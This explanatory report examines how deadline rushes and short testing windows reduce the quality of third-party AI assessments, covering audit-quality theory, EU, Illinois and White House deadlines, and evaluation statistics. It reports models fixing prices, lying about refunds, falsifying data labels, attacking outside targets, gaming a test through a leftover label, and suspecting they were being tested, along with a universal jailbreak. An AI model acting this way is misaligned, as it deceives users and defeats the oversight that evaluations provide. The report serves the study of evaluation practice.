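# How deadline rushes affect the quality of third-party AI assessment

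## What third-party AI assessors do and what makes an assessment good

A third-party AI assessor is an organisation outside the developer and the deployer that tests, audits or certifies an AI system or the company behind it. Some assessors are non-profits with a few dozen staff, some are government institutes, and some are commercial auditors or testing laboratories. There is demand for their work because customers, investors and regulators have reasons not to rely on a developer's claims about its own safety.

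Assessments usually have a deadline, because a law is taking effect, a customer wants a certificate before it signs, or a product is about to launch. When many companies face the same deadline, their requests bunch up shortly before it and cause a demand spike. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have been through similar rushes, and their record offers some evidence on whether rushed assessments are worse, and why. Any answer for AI is still partly a forecast, because several of the largest AI audit deadlines don't fall until 2027 and 2028.

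Demand for third-party AI assessment is growing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, cites calls from industry, recent state laws, federal bills and executive action, all aimed at making such assessment more formal. The group also warned that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

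### Evaluation, audit and certification

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) lists auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points), evaluation and assurance as terms that people often use interchangeably. To judge how a deadline affects an assessment, it helps to distinguish at least evaluation, audit and certification.

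An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a kind the institute uses often, the "capture the flag" exercise. The evaluators give the model software tools and a target computer, and the model succeeds if it finds a "flag" hidden there. Software can score the attempt automatically, and the result measures the model's hacking skill.

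An audit checks a company's claims, records or practices against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case. Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR, a non-profit better known for running evaluations, reviewed the report's argument and the evidence for it, covering Anthropic's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first to reach even the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

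In certification, an assessor attests that a product meets a standard, and the maker can show the certificate to buyers. Underwriters Laboratories does this for consumer products. Manufacturers choose to pay for it because people may avoid goods that lack a trusted outsider's mark. Under EU product law, the assessor is often a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check that products comply. By early 2025, the AI Security Institute had written that the science of evaluating the most capable AI models was too young to certify that a system is safe. The underlying difficulty, which remains, is that nobody can show that testing has found the worst a model can do.

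Even a single developer may want different things from outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes some assessors who confirm the company's own results, by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning, and others who test the model with their own methods. It also describes specialists, such as biosecurity experts, who help the internal team. This third role is closer to consulting than to checking, but the phrase "external experts" in a public document could refer to any of the three.

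### How an engagement runs

An engagement is one assessment job for one client, with an agreed scope, fee and end date. The assessor and client first settle the scope, meaning which system, which risks and which of the company's claims the job will cover. Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors who see non-public information mostly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and for deception by the model. These assessors seldom look at how the company is run.

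The contract then sets the scope of the assessment, the assessor's access and the right to publish. Almost all of these contracts are confidential, one-off deals, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms. The publication clause can matter as much as anything in the testing plan, because it may determine before work starts who controls what the public learns.

Evaluators get different levels of access to a model. Most have "black-box" access, meaning they send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. Deeper access may include the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out), its internal weights, details of its training, or a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A refusal shows only that the safeguards held on that attempt, and the AI Security Institute considers a helpful-only version important for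 finding out what a model can do.

The testing window is the time an assessor has access to a model before the report is due. The assessor may get a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that can differ from the one the company later releases.

For the testing itself, the AI Security Institute has sketched three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
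| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's full ability, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies comparing how people do a task with and without the model | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. The institute left open how often a light test misses something a heavier one would have caught. This gap matters because the heavier test is never run when the light one wrongly finds no problem.

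The assessor then drafts its findings, though the institute prepares much of its draft, including the form of its main claims, before it receives the model, to leave time for checking. The client then reviews the draft. This review is useful because assessors make factual mistakes, some details would help attackers, and a developer that learns of a flaw before release can repair it. Developers did repair flaws after pre-release tests by the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the review also lets the client argue for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues want a structured procedure that lets companies correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

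Published accounts of third-party assessments often give little detail. They usually appear in the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's behaviour and risks, and many cards mention outside assessors only in general terms. Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors. Some assessors, including METR, publish fuller accounts of their own.

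The client usually chooses the assessor and often pays it, as companies choose and pay their auditors and bond issuers pay for their credit ratings. Philanthropy covers part of the cost of AI assessment, and the UK institute receives about £66 million a year in public funding. But an assessor that takes no fee from a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, so an assessor that falls out with one may not get access to its next model.

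### A definition of quality

Accounting researchers have argued for decades over what makes an audit good. Many start from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), which defines audit quality as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and also "report the breach". For AI, the counterpart of a breach might be a dangerous capability that the developer missed, a safeguard that fails under attack, or a safety claim that the company's own records contradict.

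"Market-assessed" refers to what outsiders believe about the auditor. Without it, assessment quality is the actual chance that an assessor finds a real problem and reports it:

**Assessment quality = P(found) × P(reported, given found)**

The first term is the chance that the assessor finds a problem that exists. Time and skill mainly affect this term, because a tester with three more weeks can try more attacks, and an experienced tester knows which to try first. The second term is the chance that the assessor reports a problem it has found. Independence mainly affects this term, because an assessor with nothing to lose by reporting a problem has little reason to keep quiet.

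An assessment's scope limits what the assessor can find and report. A test for biological risk will not reveal poor security around the model's weights, and if the assessor notices the problem anyway, the contract may provide no way to report it.

The division is slightly too simple. An assessor anxious to keep a client may also look less hard, and one who finds a problem on the last afternoon may drop it because there is no time to confirm it. Still, the division separates failures that need different remedies, since more testing time does little to help an assessor who is afraid to publish.

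For example, suppose an assessor has a 60% chance of finding a given problem and a 90% chance of reporting it once found. Quality is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If a rush halves the chance of finding the problem, quality falls to 27%. Even if the assessor reported every problem it found, quality would rise only to 30%.

The same numbers affect how much a clean report should reassure a reader. If a reader starts out believing there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, and assessors never report problems that do not exist, a clean report from the unhurried assessor should lower that estimate to about 16%, but one from the hurried assessor should lower it only to about 24%. A reader who cannot tell the two assessors apart will trust the hurried one's report too much.

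Mark DeFond and Jieying Zhang objected in 2014 that DeAngelo's definition reduces auditing to a yes-or-no search for rule violations, according to *A Review of the Concept and Measures of Audit Quality*, Montenegro and Bras's 2018 survey of three decades of research. They preferred to define higher quality as greater assurance that the accounts faithfully reflect the underlying business. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition and DeFond and Zhang's as the two most cited.

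The objection is partly valid for AI too, because many evaluations produce a measurement and there may be no breach to report. Counting a serious underestimate of a model's abilities as a missed problem partly answers the objection.

Some evidence also suggests that people who know audits care most about finding problems. In *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025), experienced participants made a series of 12 comparisons between two audit teams. A team's past accuracy explained more of their choices than partner experience, regulatory record or quality controls did. The sample was small, at just over 200 observations, and participants were told how accurate each team had been, which buyers of AI assessments mostly don't know.

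### Why readers cannot easily see quality

A clean report may mean that the system has no serious problem, that the assessor missed one, or that the assessor found one and left it out. Readers can't tell which from the report alone.

Later events do not reliably show whether an assessment was good. A poor audit can come to light if the client collapses or somebody sues, but Montenegro and Bras note that detectable audit failures are relatively few. AI assessments are even harder to judge in hindsight because developers keep changing their systems. If a model misbehaves six months after an assessment, the fault may lie in a version the assessor never tested.

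Readers also cannot easily inspect the work behind the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often omit details of method. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model on published test questions and spoil the test, but it still makes the work harder to check.

Financial markets had this problem long before AI did. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argued that outsiders judge an auditor's credibility by its brand name because they cannot see the details of the examination. DeAngelo had proposed judging auditors by size, since a firm with many clients could lose them all if it were caught shielding one. Simunic and Stein found the link between size and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. On this account, size is mostly a guide to whether an auditor will report a breach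 it has found, and Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron showed that size does not guarantee even that.

Researchers have tried other indirect measures of audit quality, such as the fee, on the theory that a higher fee buys more hours of work. Some studies of British, American and Australian companies found that the largest audit firms charge a premium, but others using data from the same countries did not. The US audit regulator proposed 28 possible indicators of quality in 2015. AI assessment is much younger and has no comparable record of fees, inspections and lawsuits, so its readers have even less evidence for judging quality than investors do.

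A client in a hurry can therefore buy less work without its customers noticing. The assessor may run fewer tests or skip the slow ones, and so miss problems that a full engagement would have found. New firms may take the jobs that established assessors have no time for, before their staff have learned where to look for problems. Assessors may issue templated reports, reusing text or findings from other clients' reports without doing the work they describe. Client capture, in which an assessor's judgement shifts in favour of a client it depends on for fees, access or future work, may also lead the assessor to leave a problem it has found out of the report.

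## The deadlines that create demand and the assessors available to meet it

Whether a client has to hurry depends on the date it faces, and on whether it must hire an outsider at all. The EU's AI Act reaches many more companies than any of the American measures, but it lets many makers of high-risk systems do the checking themselves. These are the main dates as of early December 2026:

| Date | What falls due | Who does the assessment |
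|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies in a voluntary White House accord hire an external auditor | Undefined |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Usually the maker; a notified body for some biometric systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual audits start for the largest frontier developers under Illinois law | An independent third party |
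| 2 August 2028 | EU rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products | Depends on the law for that product |

### Which EU systems need a notified body

The AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including those for toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

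The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the product rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. A shortage of assessors was therefore already part of the reason for the delay.

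A conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a system meets the requirements. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently need a notified body to carry out this check. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. Their makers may still do the assessment themselves if they have applied harmonised standards, the official European standards that count as evidence of compliance. For every other use on the list, the maker assesses its own system. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, will have a lot of work to do before December 2027 but won't need a notified body.

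Under the product rules, AI is high-risk only if it is a product's safety component or the product itself, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment. AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to its product keeps this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If those are still incomplete in 2028, manufacturers that had planned to assess themselves will need a notified body, and they may find this out close to the deadline. This is probably the biggest unknown in the size of the EU spike in demand.

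Machinery is now treated separately. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by the same date in August 2028. Makers of AI-driven machines may still need an outside assessor, but they will look for one under that law.

The Act also exempts many systems that are already on sale. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units afterwards without a new assessment. This gives companies a reason to rush products to market before the date, which would reduce some of the demand on notified bodies. A significant design change ends the exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How long the reduction lasts therefore depends on how often developers redesign their systems, and AI developers do so frequently.

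Far fewer companies will therefore need a notified body than have a high-risk system. Firms that sell compliance services have an interest in confusing the two groups, and a forecast of the spike in demand that counts every high-risk system will be far too high. Many companies will pay for outside help anyway, to reassure customers or their own lawyers, but they can choose when to buy it.

### The Illinois audits

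On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit rule only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York use the same revenue threshold, but neither state requires an audit.

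A developer must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, a company that has already trained a large enough model and passes $500 million during 2028 will first qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor by about 1 April. Developers that qualify later may therefore tend to share a deadline.

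The audit rule sets a date for retaining an auditor, 1 January 2028, but no deadline for finishing the first audit. The developer's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which is much of what the auditor will check, starts the same day, so an auditor who began work that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first reports will therefore probably be spread over 2028, unless developers decide to publish together.

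The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for material about unreleased models, but they slow the work, and an auditor on site can't easily split the reading with colleagues elsewhere.

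The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. These requirements make it harder to pass off a cursory audit as a full one, though they set no minimum number of hours.

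Failing to have the audit done is a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, so the fine alone is a weak reason to pay a high price for a scarce auditor. A public lawsuit over a skipped safety audit would probably worry a developer more.

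Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. If several did, some of the work would move into 2027, and auditors would get practice without a legal deadline. The Illinois General Assembly also allowed developers to comply with a future federal audit requirement instead of the state's, if the state designates it as equivalent, so one audit could meet both requirements.

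### The White House accord and pre-release access

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' findings. The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

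The companies and the White House first agreed on dates for the accord on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire its external auditor, have an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

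The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. They also have only four weeks, over the end-of-year holidays, to choose a firm, check for conflicts of interest and settle the scope, access and publication terms. A company that started looking in September may manage this comfortably, but others may well pick a firm they already use, or sign a vague contract and leave the details for later. The agreed dates include no deadline for finishing the audits, so the haste affects the choice of assessor and the terms more than the testing.

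The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favours accredited firms. The objection is still a good one, because a company short of time could satisfy the accord by hiring almost anyone.

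A separate executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with an advanced model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already announced voluntary early-access agreements with several developers on 5 May, according to EY, the accounting and consulting firm.

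The difference between 30 and 90 days matters most when launches overlap. Testers who receive three models in the same month could stagger the work over 90 days, but in 30 days they must divide their staff among all three. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The administration finished its framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, but an official would not say whether it would be published, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by AI policy advocates and dated 9 September, asks the president to release it.

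### Launches, customers and two kinds of spike

The developer sets the date of a product launch, often for commercial reasons, and may bring it forward when a rival releases something. An assessor can plan years ahead for the 2 August 2028 deadline, but may hear of a launch only weeks before it. Competing developers also tend to release models close together, so their requests can reach the same few assessors in the same month.

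Demand from customers may be steadier. Desai points to a new joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company with a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, an established kind of report on how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests that assessors run on AI agents every quarter. Quarterly retesting adds a lot of work, but the work is steady, so a firm can hire permanent staff for it. Customer deadlines are also scattered across the year, except when many buyers adopt the same requirement at once.

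These sources of demand produce two kinds of spike. In a routine spike, many clients need broadly similar jobs, such as conformity assessments of medical software or certificates for customer-service agents. Assessment firms can teach new staff a standard method, and if one firm is full, a client can try another. The EU product deadline and most customer requirements produce routine spikes.

The other kind involves few clients, but each needs very rare expertise. The Illinois audits, the accord and pre-release testing are all of this kind. Few people can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it is hiding its abilities during a test, and an accounting firm can't train more of them in a few months.

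This second market is fragile. Suppose only three teams can audit a frontier developer, and each can complete one audit a quarter. Together they can do 12 a year, twice what six developers need if each is audited annually. But if all six want their reports in the same quarter, three won't get one that quarter, and if one team loses its lead expert, capacity falls by a third. In a market of 20 similar firms, losing one would reduce capacity by only 5%.

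### Who is available

Before lawmakers adopted the July regulation, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act could start only after the EU and the member states adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, few or no notified bodies are designated under the AI Act for medical products today, and any estimate of how many will be in 2028 is a guess.

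A body must also be designated before it can assess clients. If designation opens in March 2027 and takes a year, which is an assumption, the body will have about five months to assess its clients before August 2028. Team-NB expected "bottlenecks, and capacity issues towards the end of the deadline". It added that late standards would make each assessment more complex, so the same staff would complete fewer.

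Team-NB has a stake in the outcome, because its members would do this work and would benefit from an easier route to designation. It also represents only one product sector. But its members know their own workloads best, and the lawmakers also admitted that the assessment system was late.

The final regulation eases the problem somewhat. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products before they have an AI designation. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, they can use a single application for both designations. The regulation's preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product rules apply, but the article sets only the application deadline. A body still waiting for a decision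 in the spring of 2028 may be unsure whether it can take on AI work when demand is likely to be highest.

A count of notified bodies will also overstate how many are available to any one client. The European Union has created 11 codes for product laws and three for kinds of biometric system, plus others for the underlying technology, such as image processing or generative AI. A body's designation covers only the codes it has applied for and received. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, cannot use a notified body designated only for toys, even if that body has time to spare.

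The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment of some systems, including certain ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the Commission must pass that work on to notified bodies, so this arrangement adds no assessors.

The supply of auditors for Illinois is even less certain. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column for accountants, objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law calls for work consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and for technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Accounting firms have long experience of auditing, but the people who understand frontier models mostly work elsewhere, many of them for the developers.

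The complaint is a little too strong, because an auditor may contract with experts instead of employing them. An accounting firm could team up with an evaluation group, or an evaluation group could learn audit procedure. METR, one such group, has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. But if three firms bid for work and all name the same few specialists, developers have less choice than it seems. The law also rules out an auditor if either it or the developer has a financial interest in the other. No one has yet carried out an audit under the law, so nobody knows how strictly the state will interpret its competence test.

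The accord may determine early who does some of the Illinois audits. An auditor that a developer hires in December 2026 will have worked with the company for a year by the time the Illinois rule starts, and will be the easy choice for that audit too. This would relieve the pressure on the supply of auditors in 2028, but hiring decisions made in four weeks, with no agreed qualifications, would shape the market for much longer.

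### How a market with enough assessors can run short

Even a market with plenty of assessors can fail to meet a deadline. Suppose 20 firms can each do two full assessments a month, and 300 clients need one within a year. The firms can do 480 in that time, which is more than enough.

Now suppose that only 90 clients order in the first nine months, and the other 210 order in the last three. In the first nine months the firms could have done 360 assessments, and they can't save the unused time for later. In the last three months they can do 120. Something has to happen to the other 90 jobs:

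| Adjustment | In the example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 90 clients wait, and the last gets its report more than two months late | The missed date |
| Higher prices | The 120 clients who pay most get full assessments | Little, since fees are often private |
| Fewer hours | All 210 get a report on time, with 57% of the proper hours | Almost nothing |
| New entrants | Newcomers do 90 jobs, or 43% of the late work | The firm's name, but not how well it works |
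| Weaker criteria | Assessors check less for each client | The narrower scope, if the report describes it |
| Moved date | The firms clear the extra 90 jobs in another two and a quarter months | The new date |

A real market would mix these. Suppose the 20 firms work overtime and raise their output in the final quarter from 120 to 144 assessments, while new firms take 24 of the 210 clients. The established firms then have 186 clients but only enough time to assess 144 properly, so each client gets about 77% of the hours it should. All 210 reports arrive on time, and most may look the same as reports from a quiet month.

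A lower-quality assessment delivered on time suits both the client and the assessor. The client gets its report by the deadline and the assessor gets its fee, without the embarrassment of a queue or a postponed date. This is the main reason to expect a shortage of assessors to lower quality at least somewhat, even where there is no sign of delay.

Higher prices do little to relieve the shortage in the final quarter, because nobody can train an experienced assessor in three months. The available assessors go to the clients who will pay the most, and small companies are likely to lose out. A discount for the quiet months could help more. If 90 of the 210 late clients took it, the shortage would disappear. But some clients order late because their product is unfinished or the standards are not yet out, and others may hope for another postponement. A discount won't get those clients to order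 earlier.

The example treats all 20 firms as interchangeable, which makes the problem look easier than it would be under the EU's system of codes. It also assumes that a client can't avoid third-party assessment, but some EU manufacturers can assess themselves or keep selling an existing design.

The likely adjustment differs by deadline, though the only evidence for this is the rules themselves. An assessment firm can't enter the EU market without a designation, and a manufacturer that needs a certificate can't lawfully sell without it, so queues are the most likely result in August 2028. Illinois requires no designation, only a competence test that nobody has yet applied, so new assessors are more likely to enter the market there. Under the accord, a company that can't find a thorough auditor in time can agree on a narrower audit with a less thorough one and still keep its promise. When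 a developer has announced a launch, the testing usually gets shorter.

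## How short testing windows weaken an AI evaluation

A launch date fixes the end of the testing window, so an evaluator who receives the model late has less time to test it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers now get far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with usage limits that prevent large tests before release. Axios didn't say how many testers it had spoken to, so its article is evidence that these constraints exist, but not of how common they are.

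### What has to fit into the window

An evaluator first has to set up access, sometimes to several versions of the model. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software.

Next, the evaluator adapts its tests, because last year's may be too easy or may miss a newly discovered danger. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute built a new test for it because models had attacked real open-source software projects. The model works on a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where someone appears to have left internet access on by accident, and the institute watches whether it attacks outsiders (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

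The evaluator also has to draw out the model's full ability. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance in one of the company's own tests. An evaluator with time for only the standard scaffold would have unknowingly reported less than half of what the model could do on that test.

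Many trials take minutes, but some take much longer and can't be hurried by adding staff. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack. Experts then noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Those 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day window, even with the computers running all night. Studies with people are even slower. In one of Anthropic's biology studies, participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write their reports, which experts then had to grade.

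Somebody also has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, because a score can mislead. OpenAI found from transcripts that some checkpoints had used a label the designers had left in a protein test's software to work out how many correct answers each question had. In Andon Labs' test, a simulated vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 earned the best result so far. The model had also tried to fix prices with its competitors and lied to customers about refunds, which the final bank balance could not show.

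Anything odd in the transcripts needs follow-up, which can take longer than the testing window. In the institute's new test, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets but often suspected the environment was a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case when OpenAI described the test in its system card.

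Finally, the evaluator checks the results and writes them up. Set-up and write-up take roughly the same time however long the window is, so a shorter window mainly reduces testing time. If each takes one day, a 15-day window leaves 13 days for testing and a three-day window leaves one. Cutting the window by 80% therefore cuts testing time by 92%. An evaluator can limit the loss by drafting early, as the institute does, or by writing after its access ends.

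### Which steps go first

When testing time is cut, evaluators usually keep ready-made automated tests, because these start quickly and always produce a number. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public evaluation reports and earlier research, and concluded that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. Such evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses. This conclusion rests on what evaluators report about their own work, as the paper did not compare the results of running the same evaluation for one week and for four.

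When the institute tested whether people can monitor GPT-6 Astra, it finished four tests in which the model answers questions or solves problems, but it could not complete its agentic tests, in which the model carries out a long task with tools. It warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It listed the incomplete tests and the limited time as separate limitations, so time may not be the only reason the agentic tests were incomplete.

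Transcript reading and follow-up are probably also among the first tasks to be cut short, because they come late and every earlier delay leaves less time for them. This is hard to confirm from outside.

An evaluator with a short window may also lack time to test a fix. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant tested without its outer layer of safety filters rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a new variant, which refused every such request. SecureBio received updated configurations on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release. An evaluator whose access had ended after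 three days might have found the problem but could not have tested the fix.

The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method for getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but in April 2026 the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Lack of time may not have been the reason it couldn't. The case shows that evaluators can discover a serious problem within hours if it is easy enough to find, so those with little time mostly miss the harder problems.

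### Rare behaviour and the number of runs

Some problems are hard to find because they are rare. A model might do a task honestly hundreds of times and then falsify the data once. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it behaves well in all of n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

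If the model misbehaves in one run in 500, an evaluator who does 1,500 runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 runs, the chance is 45%. For comparison:

| True rate | 300 runs | 1,500 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 6% | 26% | 86% |

If usage limits allow 100 runs a day, an evaluator needs 15 days for 1,500 runs and can complete only 300 in three days. Cutting the window from 15 days to three therefore lowers the chance of finding this problem from 95% to 45%, even if the evaluator is just as skilled and honest. Raising the limit to 500 runs a day would allow all 1,500 runs in three days, so for problems of this kind, usage limits matter as much as the number of days.

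The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a clean result. An evaluator that sees no misbehaviour in n runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be almost one in 100. Even at one in 500, a model that does a million tasks a day would misbehave 2,000 times a day.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including two with fast access. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsification, and could easily have concluded that the new model never falsified labels. Fast access made up for much of the short testing window.

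Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing window was limited and the model often voiced suspicion in its reasoning that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, it voiced this suspicion in 50.6% of samples.

The second reason shows a limit of the formula. The formula uses p, the rate of misbehaviour in the test, which may differ from the rate in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it detects every test, then p is zero throughout the evaluation and no number of runs will reveal the misbehaviour.

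The formula also assumes independent runs, and repeating one scenario 1,500 times mostly provides information about that scenario. Suppose one scenario in 50 can trigger misbehavior, and the model misbehaves in one in ten runs of those scenarios. The average rate across all scenarios is still one in 500. But an evaluator with time to write only ten scenarios, who runs each 150 times, has about an 18% chance of catching the problem, because most likely none of the ten can trigger it. Computers can repeat a scenario overnight, but people usually have to design and check new ones, so a short window limits variety even when access is fast.

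Small changes of wording can also greatly change how often a model shows a behaviour. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking test, GPT-6 Astra took malicious action in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither figure is the model's overall rate. An evaluator who tried only the stricter wording, with 100 runs, would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

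The formula also doesn't account for misbehaviour that happens in a run but goes unnoticed. If the reviewer or the scoring software misses 40% of cases, the chance of catching a one-in-500 problem in 1,500 runs falls from 95% to 83%. When an evaluation measures what a model *can* do, more runs with a poor scaffold may just repeat the same underestimate.

### How long the windows are

No complete record of testing windows exists. For the period up to April 2026, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations that developers and evaluators had disclosed, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some entries by hand. The table combines part of that list with figures from later reports:

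| Model and release | Assessor | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
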